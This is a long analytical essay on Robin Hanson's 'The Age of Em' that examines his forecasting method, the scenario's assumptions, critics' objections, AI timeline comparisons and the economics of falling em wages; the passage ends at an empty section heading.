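# Forecasting a society of brain emulations with standard social science

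## The forecast and its claim about method

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one yet. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson supposes that engineers learn to make them cheaply, and he tries to work out what society would look like afterwards. He calls a running emulation an "em". Hanson applies results he takes to be widely accepted in economics, sociology, psychology and physics, rather than inventing details as a novelist would. He covers almost everything, including wages, cooling pipes, city sizes, marriage and swear words.

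Hanson teaches at George Mason University. He has a doctorate in social science and master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and he worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. This background explains much about the book. Technically trained people had discussed brain emulation for decades, mostly asking whether it was possible and whether an emulation would be conscious. Hanson thought they had skipped the social questions because they did not believe social scientists had any answers.

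### What an em is

Hanson explains emulation by comparison with old software. If a useful program runs only on an obsolete computer, its owner can watch what it does, guess how it works and write a new one to match, which takes a good understanding of the original. Or she can write an emulator, software that makes a new computer behave like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that he has the second approach in mind for brains. It requires scans that record a brain's cells in fine spatial and chemical detail, a working model of how each type of cell processes signals, and computers cheap enough to run the result. None of these is good enough yet, but Hanson guesses that all three will be within about a century. He does not think anyone needs to understand how thinking arises from the cells.

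A brain emulation, or em, would be a person in most of the ways that matter to a social scientist. If technicians scanned someone today and started the model tomorrow, Hanson told the writer Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, the em would remember being that person the day before and would need convincing that it was the emulation. It would argue, fall in love and care about status. Hanson thinks the social sciences apply to ems because economists and psychologists have studied humans, and their findings should hold to some extent for a faithful copy of a human, whereas a machine designed from scratch might have any goals. He leaves the question of whether ems feel anything to philosophers, since predictions about wages and cities depend on how ems behave.

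### Copying, speed and storage

A human mind on a computer is a file, so it can be copied. An employer with a thousand vacancies today has to find a thousand people, each of whom took about twenty years to raise and educate. The essayist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), imagines Google with a thousand openings for programmers. The company could find one very clever, very hard-working woman and copy her a thousand times. Every copy would start with her skills, so only she would need training. More important, the number of workers would no longer depend on births. Hanson expects factories to produce labour as fast as they produce other equipment.

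A computer can also run the same model faster or slower. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. At a thousand times human speed, which he thinks typical, an em lives through nearly three years in one calendar day. Running slowly saves money. Alexander gives the example of an em that costs $100 a year to run at human speed and has $10 in savings, which earns 1 percent, or ten cents a year. That pays for a thousandth of human speed, so the em can live on its interest for as long as the bond keeps paying and the computers keep running, though it will experience only about a week every twenty years.

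Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save archive copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so an em in an accident need lose only its latest memories, and an employer could restart a worker from any saved moment. In Alexander's example, a hospital saves a surgeon after a good night's sleep, starts a copy of her each morning, and replaces it with another fresh copy when it tires. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work, because they cost a half or a third as much as workers who must also rest. However, whatever a spur learns on the job is lost when it ends.

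### From the 1994 essay to the 2016 book

Hanson first set out the idea in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay in the small magazine *Extropy*. ("Upload" was then his word for an em.) He conceded that the future is hard to predict and that most attempts end up vague, but he thought this scenario was an exception. He reasoned that if people learn to copy brains before they learn to design minds, the new workers will have familiar motives and abilities, so one can say something about what they will do.

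The essay's main argument is about a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't particularly want the company, but she agrees if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. A few such lawyers, by continuing to agree, are enough to bring the pay of contract lawyers down to the least that any one of them will accept. Hanson concluded from this, among other things, that selection would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short. He also calculated that an upload 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times faster than a person while drawing 16 watts, so that it would glow in air like Tinkerbell. The essay ends by advising readers to diversify their assets, consider whether they would make good uploads, and help to speed the technology.

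The book grew over the next two decades. The interviewer Nikola Danaylov read a draft some years before publication and accused Hanson of passing off libertarian politics as science. Hanson writes in the closing chapter, *Finale*, that more than 150 people commented on drafts. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller, who calls the book "the culmination of a quarter-century journey". A revised paperback followed in 2018 with 18 percent more text and 42 percent more citations. The book keeps the premise and the falling wages of the 1994 essay. But the essay mostly gives directions of change, while in the book Hanson estimates the size of the changes and extends the analysis to romance, religion and conversation, where his conclusions are more steps removed from the premise and have less theory to support them.

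Six readers questioned Hanson's reasoning most closely. Bryan Caplan, an economist, wants more futurism of this kind but thinks the book is badly argued; he listed ten weaknesses at Econlib (2016). Henry Farrell, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts in Washington Monthly that social science can yield such specific predictions. Paul Musgrave, also a political scientist, welcomes the attempt in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em* (2016) but finds it too optimistic about war. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote the first academic review, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017). Anders Sandberg, who researches the long-term future and brain emulation, asks in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* what sort of forecast the book contains. Alexander admires the book but distrusts many of its arguments. Hanson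 replied to several of these readers on his blog.

### The predicted world

Hanson expects the em era to begin in the next century or so, when ems become cheap enough to displace people in almost every job. In his forecast, there are trillions of ems within a few years. Anyone may make another copy wherever it is profitable, and competition pushes wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Most ems work for half or more of their waking hours. Most are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive humans, and all copies of the same person form a clan, which acts for its members in finance, law and politics.

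The economy doubles about once a month, compared with roughly every fifteen years today. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume, and they live and work mainly in virtual reality. They are poor but suffer no hunger, dirt or disease. Their poverty brings a drift back towards the values of farming societies, such as religion, hierarchy and industriousness.

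Biological humans live far from the em cities and earn no wages. As a group they start out owning everything, so those with a stake in the em economy grow rich fast even as the human share of total wealth falls. Those without a stake are "likely to starve", a phrase Baum quotes from the book. The era may last only a year or two of calendar time, which a typical em experiences as one or two thousand years. Hanson does not claim to know what follows it.

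### What Hanson claims for social science

Hanson told Fitch that historians have documents and artefacts, and fill the gaps between them with theory, whether or not they admit it. A student of the future does much the same with fewer details to work from. The forecast therefore depends mostly on theory and on the assumptions that define the scenario, chiefly that ems arrive before other machines match people, that nobody can redesign ems much, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

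This amounts to two claims. The first is that anyone reasoning about a society without data must extrapolate from the data there are, since all observations of human societies lie in the past, as Musgrave also stresses. That is close to a truism, and it would hold even if the regularities in the data were poor. The second claim is that the regularities are good, because social scientists "do in fact know many useful things", as Hanson puts it in a passage Baum quotes, more than technologists suppose, and enough of what they know would also hold for ems. Musgrave calls this a big wager that much of social theory is as universal as certain concepts in physics, and illustrates it by saying that commodity markets would work alike in Babylon and in the Klingon Empire of *Star Trek*. Hanson's own bet is smaller, because ems are not aliens and he needs findings about humans to hold only for unusual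 humans in unusual circumstances.

Besides applying theory, he assumes that when people do something today and nobody quite knows why, ems will do it too. People swear, for example, so he expects ems to swear. This inference is weaker than the argument about the lawyer's wage, because without knowing what causes a practice, we can't check whether that cause will still exist in the new world.

Many who read the drafts rejected the whole idea of such a forecast. Some thought human behaviour impossible to understand, and others thought nobody can predict creatures smarter than themselves. Hanson replies that if the second group were right, social scientists would find clever people harder to predict than others, which seems false to him. The reply is reasonable for ems, since a fast em is a human mind with more time. Danaylov objected that outcomes depend on billions of free and partly ethical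 choices. Hanson answers in *Is Social Science Extremist?* that nobody consistently rejects forecasts on this ground, and that Danaylov did so because he found this one unpleasant. This deals with the general objection, but not with Danaylov's specific suspicion about privatised law and extra votes for faster ems. Baum, a friendlier critic, likewise thought Hanson had built his own hopes for a more efficient society into the em world.

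Farrell raises a subtler doubt. Following the philosopher Ernest Gellner, he holds that scholars can identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures but can't make specific predictions. Hanson responded in *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, by comparing weather with climate. We may be unable to predict what will happen on a given day and still be able to predict how a change in conditions shifts the whole distribution. He also pointed out that Farrell himself expects a future with more hierarchy and exploitation than the book allows, which is a forecast about distributions. This weakens Farrell's objection, but climate scientists can check their models against a long and varied record, while Hanson has only three human eras to learn from (foraging, farming and industry), none of which had workers who could be copied.

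Sandberg's version is the most useful because it identifies what to check. He observes that knowing a field differs from knowing its future, so economists can help only to the extent that they have found reliable universal rules. He agrees with Hanson that there are more such rules than outsiders believe, but suspects there may still be too few to pin down the possibilities.

### Forecast, advice or fiction

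Horgan asked Hanson whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment. Hanson said he had used one specific scenario to show how much detail standard theory can supply. He said the scenario may not happen, but that any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book. He puts the chance that events match his picture exactly at far below one in a thousand. His forecast is therefore conditional, a claim about what would happen if the stated assumptions held. He told Paula Klein of MIT, in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), that he was describing this world, not advocating it.

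Hanson says his forecast is mainly conditional on brain emulations arriving, but he does not always keep to this. In the book's summary he writes that the next era is likely to arise from brain emulations, which is a claim about whether the condition will be met. Baum criticises a passage in which Hanson proposes subsidies to speed the arrival of the em era, calling that position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". In *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that he had tried not to take much of a position on the value of the em world and had reviewed ways of judging it neutrally. Yet in his outline of the chapter that does this, the em world does well both by the standards people usually apply to distant futures and by utilitarian ones. He gave a better defence in his 1994 essay, where he argued that delay would make the transition more sudden and more unequal,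 so even someone who dislikes the prospect has a reason to hurry it if it is coming anyway. The advice therefore depends on the unconditional forecast, which he says is not his main claim.

Caplan thinks Hanson's division of pages shows bias. In a shorter Econlib piece (2016), he wrote that a neutral author would have given biological humans about half the book, whereas Hanson gives them something like 2 percent. Half seems arbitrary. Hanson says he writes little about humans because they are marginal to the em economy, which makes their fate harder to predict, and a forecaster may reasonably write most about what his theory predicts best. But Hanson also tells readers that ems are their descendants, and Caplan is right that no result in economics supports calling them that.

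Caplan coined the label "hard social science fiction" as praise in a release-day post at Econlib. He meant an analysis consistent with the known laws of social science, as hard science fiction is with those of physics. Farrell thinks that if specific prediction is impossible, the book differs little from good science fiction, and that its value, like that of novels, lies in widening readers' sense of what might happen. Hanson told Klein that his book differs from fiction by making sense in detail, and that he hoped experts in each field would judge it a mostly reasonable application of their basic results. Novelists do not ask for that judgment, and experts can make it now, whether or not anyone ever emulates a brain.

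## The assumptions the forecast starts from

The forecast is conditional on several assumptions, and Hanson sets out the main ones in the book's fourth chapter. He assumes that engineers can emulate brains, and that anyone with the hardware can copy ems and run them at different speeds. He assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to reorganise an em usefully, beyond a limited set of adjustments he calls tweaks. He also assumes that when ems arrive, other artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability. In an earlier chapter on method, he says he usually assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

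In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan wished that Hanson had spent far more time defending his foundations against the alternatives. He thought Hanson had done this well in an older article on futarchy, Hanson's scheme for letting betting markets guide government policy.

### What each stated assumption supports

In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson counts an emulation as good enough if its overall inputs and outputs are close to the original's. Every forecast in the book assumes that someone will build an emulation that meets this standard. But "close" is vague, and some forecasts need a closer copy than others.

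Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists what a viable emulation must include: the wiring between neurons, some of the other brain cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, the activity of the neurons, and the way that activity changes the wiring. If engineers reproduced everything except the changes in wiring, their ems could not form lasting memories. They could still work as spurs, since a spur and its memories last only a few hours anyway. If the biological originals underwent the training, Hanson's forecasts of wages and growth might come out much the same. His forecasts about careers, ageing and marriage would fail, since they concern people who change over years.

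The economic forecasts also depend on cheap computers. If running an em cost a thousand dollars an hour, employers would copy a few stars and leave most jobs to biological humans, and there would not be trillions of ems filling hot, crowded cities. Copying and variable speed mostly follow from an em being software, so they are hardly separate assumptions. Hanson's forecasts about clans, shared training and the supply of workers depend on copying. His forecasts of cheap retirement and a class system in which faster ems have higher status depend on variable speed.

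Hanson can treat ems as people because he assumes that their minds will be tweaked only to a limited extent. He writes that almost all ems will be near the range of human variation, and he relies on this whenever he applies a finding about human marriage, religion or friendship. Ems earn an income in his forecast because he assumes that other artificial intelligence will still be limited. In Overcoming Bias' *Em Software Engineering Bleg*, a post asking readers for help with predictions about programming, he assumed that there would still be far to go in automating all tasks, and that more income would go to renting ems than to renting other software. If other software did most of the work, ems might still marry and practice religion, but nobody could predict wages or city sizes by studying them.

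The forecast assumes that other artificial intelligence stays behind throughout the em era, not just that ems arrive first. The era is short in calendar time, but Hanson expects the many ems who write software to run faster than other workers, so other artificial intelligence has to stay behind through centuries of subjective research by an enormous workforce. The reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor considers this and the assumption that ems can be modified only slightly the most uncertain parts of the scenario. The reviewer traces both to the belief that human-level intelligence is hard to understand because it requires complex systems. If that is right, the two assumptions are linked, because a discovery that made minds easy to design would probably make ems easy to redesign as well.

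### Testing for unstated assumptions

An author may also rely on an assumption without stating it. One way to check is to redo the forecast with the suspected assumption denied and everything else unchanged. Only the predictions that change depend on the assumption, and the author ought to state and defend it, at least for those predictions.

Baum points out that the scenario assumes a world organised by markets. Hanson does say this, but much of the forecast depends on it. If a world government licensed every copy, employers could not add workers wherever it was profitable, so the em population could stay small, wages need not fall to the cost of hardware, and the economy could grow only as fast as the licences allowed. The physical limits would be the same, since computers would give off as much heat and signals would take as long to cross a city. Baum's point therefore applies to nearly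 all of the economics and to whatever Hanson infers from it.

Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but he thinks it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. In his opening chapters he says that weaker limits on reproduction may not solve the problem, since they favour whoever is best at evading them. This argument is a good reason to expect some kind of competition, but a weaker reason to expect it to take the form of free markets.

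### Whether ems are people

Caplan suspects a different hidden assumption. He objected at Econlib that Hanson only pretends to leave consciousness to the philosophers, and in fact builds the whole book on an extreme version of the view that ems are as human as anyone else. His evidence is again how few pages the book gives to biological humans. Caplan thinks an author with no opinion on consciousness would not have passed over the creatures everyone agrees are conscious to focus on the ones who might be.

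In an exchange that Caplan posted at Econlib, Hanson answered that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said he uses the ordinary words for people because he applies the human sciences to ems throughout. The book would hardly be readable, he argued, if he replaced "people" each time with a phrase about machines that act like humans, followed by a disclaimer about philosophy. He also said that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them and ems equal treatment would have meant a very short book.

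Caplan did not want awkward language, but he called the point about emphasis bizarre. In Hanson's own account, humans become extremely wealthy almost overnight and no longer need to work. Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to their status games, party politics and religion. He concluded that Hanson thinks biological humans will not deserve his interest once trillions of ems exist, which makes sense if ems are conscious but not otherwise.

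Caplan's argument about emphasis is stronger. An era of a year or two leaves little time for having children, but social scientists have studied retirement and sudden wealth, and Hanson could have applied their results just as he applied results about marriage. However, this criticism concerns Hanson's interests, and a forecast can be sound even if its author is interested in the wrong people. If ems behaved exactly as Hanson expects but felt nothing, employers would still add ems as long as they earned more than they cost, and his forecasts of wages, growth, cities and clans would be the same. Hanson would have to give up his remark that ems "think and feel like humans", and his claim that most ems find it good to be an em would become a claim about what ems would report if asked.

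Opinions about consciousness could still matter, because they affect the law. If voters and judges regarded ems as equipment, clans might never own property or hold office, and Hanson's forecasts about em politics would be doubtful. His economic forecasts depend less on the law. He allows that many legal regimes, including slavery, could govern the creation of ems, and says the rest of the book mainly depends on people usually creating ems for jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware.

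Hanson has to take a position on one question in the philosophy of mind, which is whether the brain and the mind are the same thing. Lorimer (2016), in *Books in Brief*, remarks that some readers may balk at the underlying assumption that they are. If something other than the brain's signals helps to decide what a person does, as some dualists believe, then a model of those signals will not behave like the original, and the forecast has no starting point. Hanson knows he is taking a side. In a post at Overcoming Bias, he writes that such debates are so stuck that some people should just assume a reasonable position and see where it leads.

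That is fair in a conditional forecast, as long as the author states the position. Sandberg still complains in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that Hanson did too little to make emulation plausible to the many people who will find it hard to believe. His complaint matters for Hanson's further claim that the next era is likely to come from ems, because that claim is not conditional.

### How far anyone could alter an em

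Hanson defends limited tweaking by comparing brains with badly written software. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), an exchange on a futurist mailing list, he asked a critic, Rafal Smigrodzki, to imagine receiving dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago as machine code, without the more readable source code. Hanson said it would be very hard to extract one clean, general financial system from them, and he expects it to be just as hard to extract a generic mind from examples of human brains.

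Smigrodzki thought the comparison was wrong because programmers wrote the financial software explicitly and in great detail, whereas a brain organises itself from a small number of principles, so an engineer would only have to learn those. He also argued that brains are modular. With a few hundred electrodes and some signal-processing software, researchers can already bypass the cerebellum and the spinal cord and move a limb. He thought engineers with access to every cell of an em could do far more, such as keeping its most important memories and removing the accumulated clutter.

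Hanson replied that statistical programs also learn from data, and that old ones are no easier to untangle. He added that programmers have only limited success when they try to rejuvenate old systems. Nobody knows whether brains have only a few principles or are more modular than ordinary software, and one experiment with electrodes does not establish this.

Neither Hanson nor Smigrodzki could prove his case, because it depends on facts about brains that nobody knows. But Tom West, a commenter at Econlib, made two points that favour Smigrodzki. He could not imagine anyone managing brain emulation without a vastly better understanding of how each component of the brain works, and once ems existed, researchers would have an endless supply of brains to experiment on. West also proposed that employers would remove an em's self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson had a good answer to this,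 which was that nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be removed without harming the rest. He has less of an answer to the point about experiments, since his own scenario supplies cheap copies, saved states and fast minds to do the research. The assumption that ems can be tweaked only slightly is therefore safest for the first months of the em era, and gets weaker with each subjective century after that.

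A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that ems could be altered without untangling their code, because people already use drugs to alter brains they don't understand. In some cultures workers chew coca leaves, and the mathematician Paul Erdős took amphetamines while he worked. Today, users of such drugs develop tolerance, damage their health and take too much. The reader argued that ems would avoid these problems, because they have no biological body to damage, technicians could reset the brain chemistry that causes tolerance, and software could hold the dose at a beneficial level.

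With so many copies of each worker, employers would have an enormous incentive to pay for the research, so the reader expected virtually every em to be on something like a super-drug with minimal side effects. Beyond improving concentration, an employer might stop its ems from falling in love with each other, or make them fall in love with the company. Scientists can already alter whether voles form lasting pair bonds by manipulating their brain chemicals.

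Hanson answered that much of economics applies even to people who chew coca, take amphetamines, or have been castrated. The objector accepted this but still objected to the predictions about socialising and values that Hanson takes from sociology and psychology. Economics might describe extraterrestrials, but that is no reason to expect them to form pair bonds.

To see who is right, assume that every em does run on finely controlled adjustments of this sort. Employers still add copies while the copies earn more than they cost, so wages still fall. The adjustments even help, since Hanson's forecast of very low wages already counts on about a thousand useful tweaks, as well as a thousand scanned humans, to make workers compete. Factories still turn out labour, and the hardware still needs cooling. But Hanson expects ems to be married and religious because he takes such people to be more productive.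 An employer who can get the productivity by adjusting a chemical no longer has any reason to prefer the married worker. (Caplan, too, thinks it silly to discuss ems' love lives, because he expects employers to copy robot-like humans in the first place.)

Hanson's forecast that ems will retire also depends on limited tweaking, though less obviously. He thinks that minds become less flexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. An engineer who could restore an old em's flexibility would remove the reason for retiring it. So Hanson's answer defends his forecasts of wages and growth, but not most of his forecasts about em lives.

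According to the reviewer Bayesian Investor, Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double an em's IQ before returns diminish, and gives somewhat plausible reasons why this would have little effect on his analysis. More drastic changes would end the scenario. The reviewer wonders what would happen if engineers emulated bonobos and tweaked them into something cleverer than people, which would need only a small change in Hanson's assumption about how much engineers can alter brains like ours. Nobody could use studies of people to predict how such creatures would behave, and they would compete with ems for work in the same way as other artificial intelligence.

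### Which technology comes first

Emulation has progressed since 2016, but researchers still work far below the human scale. At the SC25 supercomputing conference in 2025, a team that included Seattle's Allen Institute presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex. GeekWire reports that the simulation contains nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations per second. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, more than 8,000 times as many.

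The researchers built the mouse simulation from a database of cell types and an atlas of connections, so it is not an em, which starts from a scan of one particular brain. Yamazaki, one of the researchers, called it only the first step, and his colleague Arkhipov told the Allen Institute that the long-term goal is to model whole brains, eventually human ones. Researchers have modelled all the neurons of some much smaller animals, such as worms, but Asimov Press finds that no existing model contains every component on its list. Muir writes in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that scientists now believe human emulation will happen eventually. That supports Hanson's assumption that emulation is possible, but gives little support to his assumption about the order of arrival.

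Forecast dates for other kinds of artificial intelligence have meanwhile moved much closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares several ways of estimating when machines will do most valuable work as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect human-level systems within one to four years. The latest large survey of experts, conducted in 2023, gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than a survey one year before. The same experts gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues warn that all these methods are immature, and that the wording of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

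Hanson guessed in 2016 that ems would arrive within roughly a century, or by about 2116. If they arrived near the end of that period, other software would reach human-level ability at around the same time by even the slowest of these estimates, whereas Hanson assumes it will be less than halfway there. His assumption holds only if emulation comes much sooner than his outer limit or the forecasters are wrong by many decades. An argument that a reader of Overcoming Bias made in 2016 now looks better than the book's. The reader argued that training neural networks would be a cheaper way to get economically useful expertise than scanning a person who has it. Companies were already training networks and finding them useful, while scanning needed a whole new technology.

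Hanson has become more cautious about whether emulation will come first, though not about the speed of progress. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level artificial intelligence of any kind, said he was pretty sure it would not come in the next thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He thought emulation was a bit more likely to get there first than systems based on large language models, the kind of program that now writes text on request. This is much weaker than assuming that the rivals will be less than halfway there. He wrote it when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, before much of the evidence that led others to shorten their forecasts.

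He gave two reasons for his late date. In 1983, impressive demonstrations persuaded him to leave physics for AI research, but human-level machines turned out not to be close. Similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, so he has learned to distrust them. His second reason is income. Human labor brings in far more income than machines, and machines far more than AI, whose share has been rising very slowly. Income is a sensible measure for an economist, but it lags behind ability because firms take time to adopt systems that already work. His distrust of impressive demonstrations should also make him at least as doubtful about emulation, which has produced fewer of them.

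Emulation and AI also affect each other's progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned, in *Superintelligence* (2014), that work on emulation might instead yield neuromorphic AI, which imitates some features of the cortex without reproducing any brain faithfully. Brain research would then produce the kind of AI that Hanson assumes will not arrive before ems. AI also helps brain research, and Muir counts it among the advances that have made emulation look feasible. So fast progress in AI could bring ems sooner and still produce a rival AI first.

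### What the forecast loses if ems look less likely

A conditional forecast can be correct even if its condition is unlikely. The forecast that cheap ems would crowd into hot cities could be correct whether the chance of cheap ems is one in two or one in a thousand. But as that chance falls, the forecast becomes less useful, because planners have less reason to prepare for that world, and it becomes less likely that anyone will ever compare the forecast with events.

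Hanson thinks a one percent chance is enough to justify a book. Caplan, his most persistent critic, can believe there is a one percent chance that ems will emerge within a century, so the forecast may meet Hanson's threshold even among sceptics. Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should not rank scenarios by probability alone. They point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, without first agreeing on the odds. The em scenario may meet these criteria. But planners have limited time, and scenarios about other kinds of artificial intelligence are just as consequential and now look much more likely.

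Hanson assumes that cheap ems enter an economy where other software cannot do most jobs. If software already does most jobs when ems arrive, his account of the em labour market is not a forecast of the world they would enter. A forecast of that world would have to start from different assumptions.

Parts of the analysis, including Hanson's argument about growth, would still apply if the workers were not brain emulations. He argues that the world economy could double every few months with any kind of human-level artificial intelligence that is as cheap to rent as human workers, because factories could then make everything needed to build and run more factories, including the labour. His forecasts about clans, spurs and marriage, however, do require the workers to be copies of people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later funded Hanson to attempt a similar social analysis of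 a world dominated by AI software, assuming that no single actor controls its creation. He could still use much of his economics, but he could no longer assume that the workers would have human minds.

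## Wages, predicted from supply and demand

Hanson's forecast of low wages does not depend on ems being conscious or unaltered, and even readers who doubt his wider scenario tend to accept it. In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, the economist Eli Dourado thought Hanson had the straightforward economics exactly right, but doubted that people would behave as the scenario requires. In an early Econlib post, Caplan almost completely agreed with Hanson that human and robot wages would fall to subsistence, because intelligent machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people.

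### Where copying stops

Suppose an hour of a lawyer's work is worth $30 to employers, and the computer that runs an em lawyer costs $3 an hour to rent, power and cool. If the em works all the time, whoever pays for another copy has $27 an hour to share with that copy. People therefore keep adding copies. Each new lawyer does slightly less valuable work than the one before, so the wage falls, and copying stays profitable until the wage is close to $3. Economists call this free entry, because anyone may add workers as long as doing so is profitable.

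Hanson gave a fuller account of the stopping point in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* As a formula, it is

w = c + T / (n × h) + m

Here w is the hourly wage in a trade, c is the hourly cost of the hardware, T is the cost of training one em for the trade, n is the number of copies made after training, and h is the number of hours each copy works. The last term, m, is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of job. Another copy pays for itself when w is higher than the right-hand side, but when w is lower, nobody makes new copies and the hardware goes to other uses.

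When an emulation is copied many times, each copy's wage has to cover only a tiny share of the training cost. If it costs $1 million to train a lawyer and she works 80,000 hours in her career, she has to earn $12.50 an hour just to repay the training. If ten thousand copies of her each work that long, each has to earn only about an eighth of a cent an hour to repay it. Training adds much to wages only in trades that need few workers. Hanson suggested in 1994 that labour in those trades might sell as software does, at well above the cost of making one more copy.

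Extra pay for talent disappears in the same way. Lawyers now earn more than janitors partly because few people can practice law well, but an employer could copy the best lawyer as cheaply as the best janitor. Hanson infers, in a passage of the book that Caplan quotes at Econlib, that employers would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than today.

The hardware cost in the formula is the cost per hour worked. An em who works eight hours a day but runs at the same speed all day uses $9 of hardware for each hour of work. This is one reason wages might settle at a few times the hourly rental cost of the hardware. The factor of four in Hanson's forecast is large enough to cover this extra cost.

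### A thousand times as many workers

How many copies it takes to bring the wage down depends on how quickly extra work loses value. A common way to estimate this is the Cobb-Douglas production function,

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (buildings, tools and machines) and L is the number of workers. The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and labour, here one third and two thirds. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which in this case is two thirds of A × (K/L)^(1/3). With capital fixed, then, the wage falls with the cube root of the number of workers. To cut it from $30 to $3, a factor of ten, an economy needs 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times as many workers. An economy that started with 3 billion would need 3 trillion, and Hanson does forecast trillions of ems.

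Output rises too, but only a hundredfold. For each worker at the start, the economy produces $45 an hour, of which $30 goes to the worker and $15 to the owners of capital. At the end, the thousand workers who have replaced that one produce $4,500 an hour. Their wages come to $3,000, all of which pays for hardware, and the owners of capital get the other $1,500.

The predicted population depends heavily on where the wage stops falling. If it stopped at $12, four times the cost of the hardware, the economy would need only about 16 times as many workers instead of 1,000 times as many. So the factor of four that Hanson allows hardly affects his claim that wages fall a long way, but it makes the number of ems uncertain by a factor of 64. The population also depends on the choice of production function. Cobb-Douglas holds labour's share of income at two thirds, whereas Hanson expects the share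 to rise. That would require cheap ems to replace other capital more easily than Cobb-Douglas allows, and even more of them would then be needed to bring the wage down.

### When capital can grow too

In this example the wage falls because a thousand times as many workers share the same offices and tools. If owners built a thousand times as many offices and tools, each worker would have as much to work with as before, and the formula would again give a wage of $30. This is a serious objection to the simple version of the argument, since ems could build offices.

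Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), had already worked out a version in which all the capital can grow. Output in his model comes from labour, ordinary computers and everything else that people can build, and labour means humans plus any machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines are too expensive, nobody builds them, and human wages rise with output per person, much as they have done. Once they are cheap enough, investors build both intelligent machines and ordinary computers, and they shift their money between the two until both earn the same. The wage is then

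w = (i + d) × P

where P is the price of the computer, i is the interest rate, and d is the rate at which computer prices are falling. The owner has to earn interest on the money spent and also make up for the machine's loss of value as newer ones get cheaper.

Suppose the computer costs $10,000 and, as in Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35 percent a year. At 5 percent interest, the machine has to earn about $4,000 a year, or about 45 cents an hour if it runs nonstop, not counting electricity. Two years later the hourly figure is half that. In this model wages fall as fast as computer prices, even though investors can build as many offices as they like. The economy grows quickly, but the number of machine workers grows faster, so output per worker falls.

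Hanson got this result by assuming that interest rates stay constant while growth is steady, and that there are diminishing returns to all inputs together. With the figures he chose, doubling the labour, the computers and everything else raises output by only about 70 percent. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell drops the second assumption. If doubling every input doubles output, he argues, a wave of robot workers is like a larger human population. Investors build more capital to match, and wages need not fall. In one of his examples, the wage is proportional to the amount of capital needed to build a robot, raised to the power of capital's share of income. If that share is one third, cutting the capital needed to a thousandth lowers the wage only to a tenth of what it was.

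The wage also equals the machine's rent in Trammell's example. But capital is so productive there that interest rates are very high, so a machine can be cheap to build and still expensive to rent. If interest in the earlier example were 50 percent instead of 5, the $10,000 computer would have to earn about $8,500 a year, or nearly a dollar an hour. The very fast growth that Hanson forecasts would also tend to raise interest rates. Ems therefore spend nearly everything they earn on hardware in both models, but their wage is far too low for a biological human to live on only if there are diminishing returns or computers are very cheap.

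Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation near present conditions, because owners of land and other natural resources receive only a small share of income. Trillions of ems crowded into a few cities would be far from those conditions. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that land and energy become the limit in the longer run, because investment can't expand them. That favours Hanson's assumption for a mature em economy, but it is a weaker reason to expect very low wages in the first months.

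Biological humans could also lose out under constant returns. Trammell gives a case in which capital can either assist human workers or produce things without them. If the second use improves much faster, owners move their capital there, and human wages fall towards zero. In Hanson's paper, however, human wages can keep rising with total output if the owners of capital want some services only from real humans, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. The book's forecast that humans earn no wages assumes that few people care whether a human serves them.

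### Wages before industry

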